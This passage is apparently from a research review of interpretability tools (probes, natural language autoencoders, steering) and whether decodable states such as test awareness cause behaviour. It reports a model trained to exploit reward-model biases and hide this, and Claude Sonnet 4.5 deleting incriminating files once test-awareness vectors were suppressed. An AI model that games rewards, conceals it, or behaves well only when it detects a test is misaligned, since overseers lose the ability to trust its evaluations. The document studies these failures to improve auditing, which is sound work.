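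They began with factual questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, without any activations. The average accuracy over six kinds of fact was:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from this reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most kinds of fact. A verbaliser could therefore pass these tests by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

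Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about fictional people to separate the two models' knowledge. LIT identified a person's country in 72% of cases when it could be guessed from the name, such as Italy from an Italian name. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped. Both methods scored zero on every question when the names and answers were invented.

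They next trained the verbaliser on a set of invented people. LIT's average accuracy over six attributes was 24% when the target model had also learned about these people, and 27% when it had not. A faithful verbaliser should have done much worse in the second case, because the target had no information about them.

The scores of zero could also have arisen because the target stored the facts in its weights but didn't activate them when it read a name. In the later experiment, a simple probe on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so the activations may have contained little for any method to find. But this wouldn't explain why the verbaliser supplied facts that the target had never learned.

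### Secrets that never appear in the text

Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, and later experiments suggest that these can convey more than the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Verbalisers built for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. They had not learned the secret in training, so they must have got it from the activations. However, the activations also carry the hints, so a verbaliser could guess "moon" just because the model had written about something that lights up the night sky.

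In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between such a model's activations and the original's. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtraction removes much of what the text contributes, so this result is better evidence of privileged information.

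Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to AI agents that had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 misbehaved. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. With the autoencoder, agents could discover the cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbaliser was a copy of the misbehaving model and had learned the same facts, so the secret could have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation. That matters to anyone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular token, though it may not matter to an auditor, because the secret belongs to the model either way.

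This matters for evaluation awareness because a verbaliser might recover enough of a prompt to infer on its own that the prompt looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, since the verbaliser receives one activation and not the whole conversation. A useful control would be to give a similar model the short passage of text around each sampled token and count how often it mentions a test. Only a verbaliser count clearly above this baseline would suggest that the activations added information beyond the text.

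### Steps in a calculation

Mathematics offers a harder test, because the steps of a mental calculation don't appear in the text. In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave three open models about 900 school competition problems and made them answer at once, without writing any working. Natural language autoencoders then described the activation at the last token before the answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B got 45 right, and its descriptions did the following:

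| Description | Before right answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the answer Gemma gave | 84% | 47% |
| Singled it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% |
| At least hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Gave a reasonably coherent chain of steps | 16% | 1% |

Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, and those for Qwen2.5-7B were much worse. The descriptions sometimes revealed a plausible method, but they were too unreliable to use for following a calculation.

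We'd also expect the gap between right and wrong answers if the verbaliser had recovered the problem and made up a solution, since steps towards a right answer are easier to guess. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem alone, the best of ten allowed as good a reconstruction as the real description. One real description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which can pass for primes in some tests, and Gemma's wrong answer was the smallest Carmichael number. But Claude Opus could guess this mistake without seeing the description.

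The researchers also varied only the price of a can of soup in a problem. On these variants, all three autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than a system that always output their average activation. Their FVE was therefore below zero, although the same kind of autoencoder can score 0.7 on varied text. A tool can distinguish a problem about soup from a poem and still be too imprecise to show which number the model is using. The experiment can't show how many steps the descriptions missed, because the models may have guessed some answers or done the calculation in other layers.

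### Details that training doesn't reward

A description can also leave out something that is present in the activation. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, asked two open models survey questions with and without pressure towards a particular answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. From the words in the descriptions, a simple classifier could tell which answer the model gave, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It could barely tell whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.60. In one of these comparisons, a probe on the same activations reached 0.86, so the information was available. (The classifier did better on another dataset, but that one contained only 32 distinct claims.)

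Sood then added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training would not have rewarded the verbaliser for including it. Something similar may explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from using verbalisers to predict the effects of edits.

Graders can also miss what a description contains. Sood planted a distinctive word in every description from a case where the pressure had worked, and in none of the others. A judge that had to pick the right description from each pair could have scored 100% by noticing the word. It scored 43% for one model and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge's task was vaguer than looking for references to a test, so Anthropic's grader may well do better. Researchers who report a low count could check by inserting a few references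 to a test into descriptions and reporting how many the grader finds.

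## Does a state that can be read from activations affect what the model does?

A probe or a written description may correctly identify what a model's activations contain without showing that this content affects the model's behaviour. People often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence.

Researchers show that a property can be decoded from activations by predicting it on prompts they didn't use to build the probe. To test whether the model also uses the property, they remove or steer it and see whether the output changes.

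To show that the property *explains a particular behaviour*, researchers have to work out how much of that behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model refuses 80% of a set of requests when the prompts contain clues that they are tests, and 50% when they don't. A researcher runs the prompts with clues again, but sets the model's activation along the probe direction to the value it has without the clues. If refusals fall to 70%, this direction accounts for about 10 of the 30 points, and the clues produce the other 20 in some other way. This is called *mediation analysis*. Feng and colleagues used it to estimate that remarks about tests accounted for only 4–10% of the lost refusals.

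### Perfect prediction without any effect

A model could have activations with two entries. The first is 1 for tests and −1 for ordinary prompts. The second is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English prompts. The later layers use only the second entry, to choose the language of the reply. A probe on the first entry would distinguish tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 1, but a researcher could set that entry to 0 or 100 without changing any reply.

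*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's experiments on BERT, an older language model. That team removed properties that probes could read from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on that property.

Failed steering doesn't prove that the model ignores a property, though. Suppose an activation has two entries, s + n and n, where s is 1 for tests and −1 for ordinary prompts, and n depends on the prompt's length. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly s, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). If later layers add the entries, they get s + 2n, which depends on s. But adding the probe direction raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change and steering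 has no effect. Adding (1, 0), the direction in which tests and ordinary prompts of equal length differ, would have changed the sum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general mathematical reason why the direction that predicts best may not be the direction along which two groups differ.

The layer also matters. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of models that process several media, found that probes work best in layers where the information has fully formed. Steering usually works best earlier, when later layers can still change the outcome, though in one of the models it worked best late. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make answers more correct. All of them changed the output, but none changed it as intended, although the evaluations were small.

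A small change to a model's activations can also have an effect too weak to change its answers. In an experiment from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly, but one model never answered a "rival" truthfully. Adding the probe's direction at four strengths, up to 8.6% of the length of a typical activation vector, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength. Additions of that size are therefore unlikely to change more than about 0.3% of answers. They might still have made truthful answers slightly more probable, which a count of answers wouldn't show.

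### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe still separated true statements from false ones under this instruction, with an AUROC of 0.98.

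They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split the probe's score into parts. Each feature contributes approximately

f × (w · d)

where f is how strongly the feature fires, d is its direction and w is the probe's. Tiwari and colleagues first ranked the features by the size of w · d alone, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They then ranked them by how much a tiny change in f would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

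Next they removed 16 features at a time, by subtracting those features' contributions from the residual stream, and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how far the probe's own score moved:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features near the top of both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
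| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from garbled output. The most aligned features moved the probe's score over three times as far as the features near the top of both lists, but flipped only half as many answers. A researcher who used alignment to find the features that drive the model's answers would therefore have picked mostly the wrong ones.

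However, the features in the first row changed both the probe's score and the model's answers the most. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect what the model says. The alignment ranking does poorly largely because it ignores f, how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 that fires at 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 that fires at 5 contributes 1.5. The experiment is better evidence against choosing features by alignment alone than against using probes to find causes.

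It also shows that a feature can affect an answer in a different way from what its label suggests. In a run where Gemma was instructed to answer incorrectly on 800 statements, removing the features near the top of both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that at least 70 of those 86 statements were true. Removing "truth" features therefore made Gemma follow the instruction more often. If Gemma lied by first judging whether a statement was true and then giving the opposite answer, weakening that judgment should have produced more "True" answers to true statements. The features seem to favour the answer "True" more directly.

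All these figures come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task with two possible answers. Even within that task, the effect varied from no flips in two of the twelve groups of statements to 24% for Spanish–English translations. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features near the top of both lists then flipped 12.2% of answers, and an equal number ranked highly only by the probe flipped 8.5%. Removing 96 features from both lists flipped 31% of answers, but removing 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

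### A model that answers yes to everything

Behaviour can also reveal much less than the activations contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and one change, such as an added "not", made the other half invalid. The model answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

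The probe might have detected something about the wording instead of validity, so Villuri and colleagues ran controls. They always tested the probe on logical structures that were absent from its training data. Predicting validity from the overlap in words between conclusion and premises gave an AUROC of only 0.759, and using a separate model that turns text into vectors gave 0.642. On 73 invalid conclusions made from essentially the same words as the valid ones, the probe still reached 0.897.

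The most informative control deleted the premises. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen, but a probe on the model's activations still scored 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal must therefore come from the conclusion itself, for example from how plausible it sounds. When the change that made a conclusion invalid was a "not" or similar, as it was for 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions, the probe scored 0.933 without premises. When the change swapped who did what to whom, it scored only 0.592 without premises, against 0.915 with them. The model does seem to compute something about validity, but less well than the score of 0.964 suggests.

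A second task removed such cues. The model read an ant's moves on a grid and had to judge a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the correct final position for another ant, so using the proposed position alone gave an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. The probe reached 0.704 for two or three moves but only 0.581 for four to six.

Villuri and colleagues also found out why the logic answers were all yes. The model answers yes whenever its margin, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers yes to all four, although a threshold of 4 would separate the valid from the invalid. Qwen's real margins had an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 were above zero. Moving the threshold, without changing the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked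 examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by bringing the average margin close to zero.

Information about validity, or something correlated with it, affects the model's output probabilities, but counting yes answers doesn't reveal this. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge could be read from those probabilities. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the probe hardly improved on them, with an AUROC of 0.989 against their 0.979. But Villuri and colleagues didn't change the activations, so they haven't shown that the model uses the direction their probe found.

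They also tested probes on conclusions that the models wrote themselves. For the 4B model, ten simple properties of the visible answer, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.947 against 0.818). A probe's score can count as evidence of something hidden only after it has been compared with predictions from both the text and the output probabilities.

### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

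Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an intervention on evaluation awareness. The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence from an audit. The model never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers then selected 14 vectors that might represent the model recognising a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token.

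All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most led to misaligned actions in 0–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers disturbed the model with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effects.

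A single misaligned action for one vector is weak evidence, because a model with a true rate of 2% would take no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios about 13% of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 0 and 8 or 9 misaligned actions.

The control leaves other explanations open. The random features had the same length as the other features, but not the same length as the vectors from prompt pairs. They also probably had little to do with the scenarios, whereas a feature for suspicious content might help the model notice that someone wants it to cover up a fraud. Subtracting that feature could make the model less wary of the request rather than less aware that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may mix awareness with a tendency to behave well, but considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. This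 argument is good for the vectors from prompt pairs but weaker for the suspicion feature. A stricter control would subtract features that are active in these scenarios but unrelated to tests, such as features for deadlines or office emails.

The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, suppression led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases, but in tests about financial crime it led to none.

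Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent. A different strength could have given a different rate, so 8–9% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

Anthropic therefore also examined 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model gave without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This suggests that natural differences in these features explain little of the variation between responses. But all 1,000 responses came from tests. If the model recognised nearly all the tests, recognition hardly varied, and even a large effect on behaviour would have been hard to detect.

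### Why steering can mislead

Steering can produce behaviour that the state never causes under normal conditions. Suppose a model's activation along some direction normally lies between −1 and 1, and the model starts refusing requests only above 5. Differences within the normal range never change the model's answers, but adding 10 makes it refuse everything, which makes the direction look like a powerful cause of refusals.

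This is a practical concern because experimenters often use very large vectors, as Heidari and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did.

One of Anthropic's transcripts shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After the researchers suppressed a "testing" vector, it deleted them. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't discuss the deletion in its text, although the unsteered model usually discusses its misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics, or may simply have damaged its reasoning. In either case, the transcript doesn't show how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real.

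Researchers can compare steering vectors more fairly by controlling for how much each one disturbs the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures how much each intervention changes next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compares directions when that change is equal. The directions may still disrupt the task under study by different amounts. Researchers can also increase the steering strength gradually and record where the effect begins. If behaviour changes only when activations are far outside the range that occurs without steering, the experiment gives little evidence about ordinary use.

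Researchers can also copy a value from a matched prompt instead of adding an arbitrary amount. For example, they could run a test prompt with the direction set to the value it has on an ordinary version of the same request. This keeps the value within its natural range, but it may still never occur naturally in combination with the rest of the activations.

### Does a useful measure need a causal explanation?

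Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy to match each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. Observation can show that certain activations accompany refusals. Intervention can show that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A *counterfactual* claim concerns a single case, for example that a model which gave harmful advice would have refused if a particular activation had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Some of these may only reflect loose wording that is common in the field, such as the use of "encodes".

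On their view, even reliable steering is limited evidence of how a model normally works. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, researchers have found a way to control refusals. They haven't shown that the model normally uses that vector to decide whether to refuse, because the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well. The evidence would be stronger if the vector also worked on new kinds of prompts and didn't change unrelated behaviour.

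A developer who only wants a monitor can reply that they don't need to know whether the state affects what the model does. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but it still helps forecast them. Villuri and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-4B correctly classified 63% of the 82 conclusions that the model had misjudged. That could help someone catch errors whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a related position. The company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now measures progress by results on practical test tasks.

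Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task doesn't show when a method will stop working. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features, for example, have failed on unfamiliar data. Knowing what a probe responds to would help a developer predict such failures before release. A barometer tracks the weather through air pressure in the same way every year, but retraining a model can change what a probe responds to.

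Joshi and colleagues accept that classifying cases requires weaker guarantees than steering a model or editing its knowledge, which narrows the disagreement. A developer can also test a monitor's stability without knowing the full mechanism, by checking it on new prompts and after each round of training. Relying on such tests is reasonable as long as someone can find out which flagged cases were real. That is often impossible for strategic deception or unspoken awareness of a test, and a causal account of the probe is then one of the few remaining reasons to trust it on new cases.

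A probe can be valid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense even if the model never uses the information the probe measures. But to claim that a model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, a developer needs more than the probe's score. They need to show that changing the recognition changes the behaviour.
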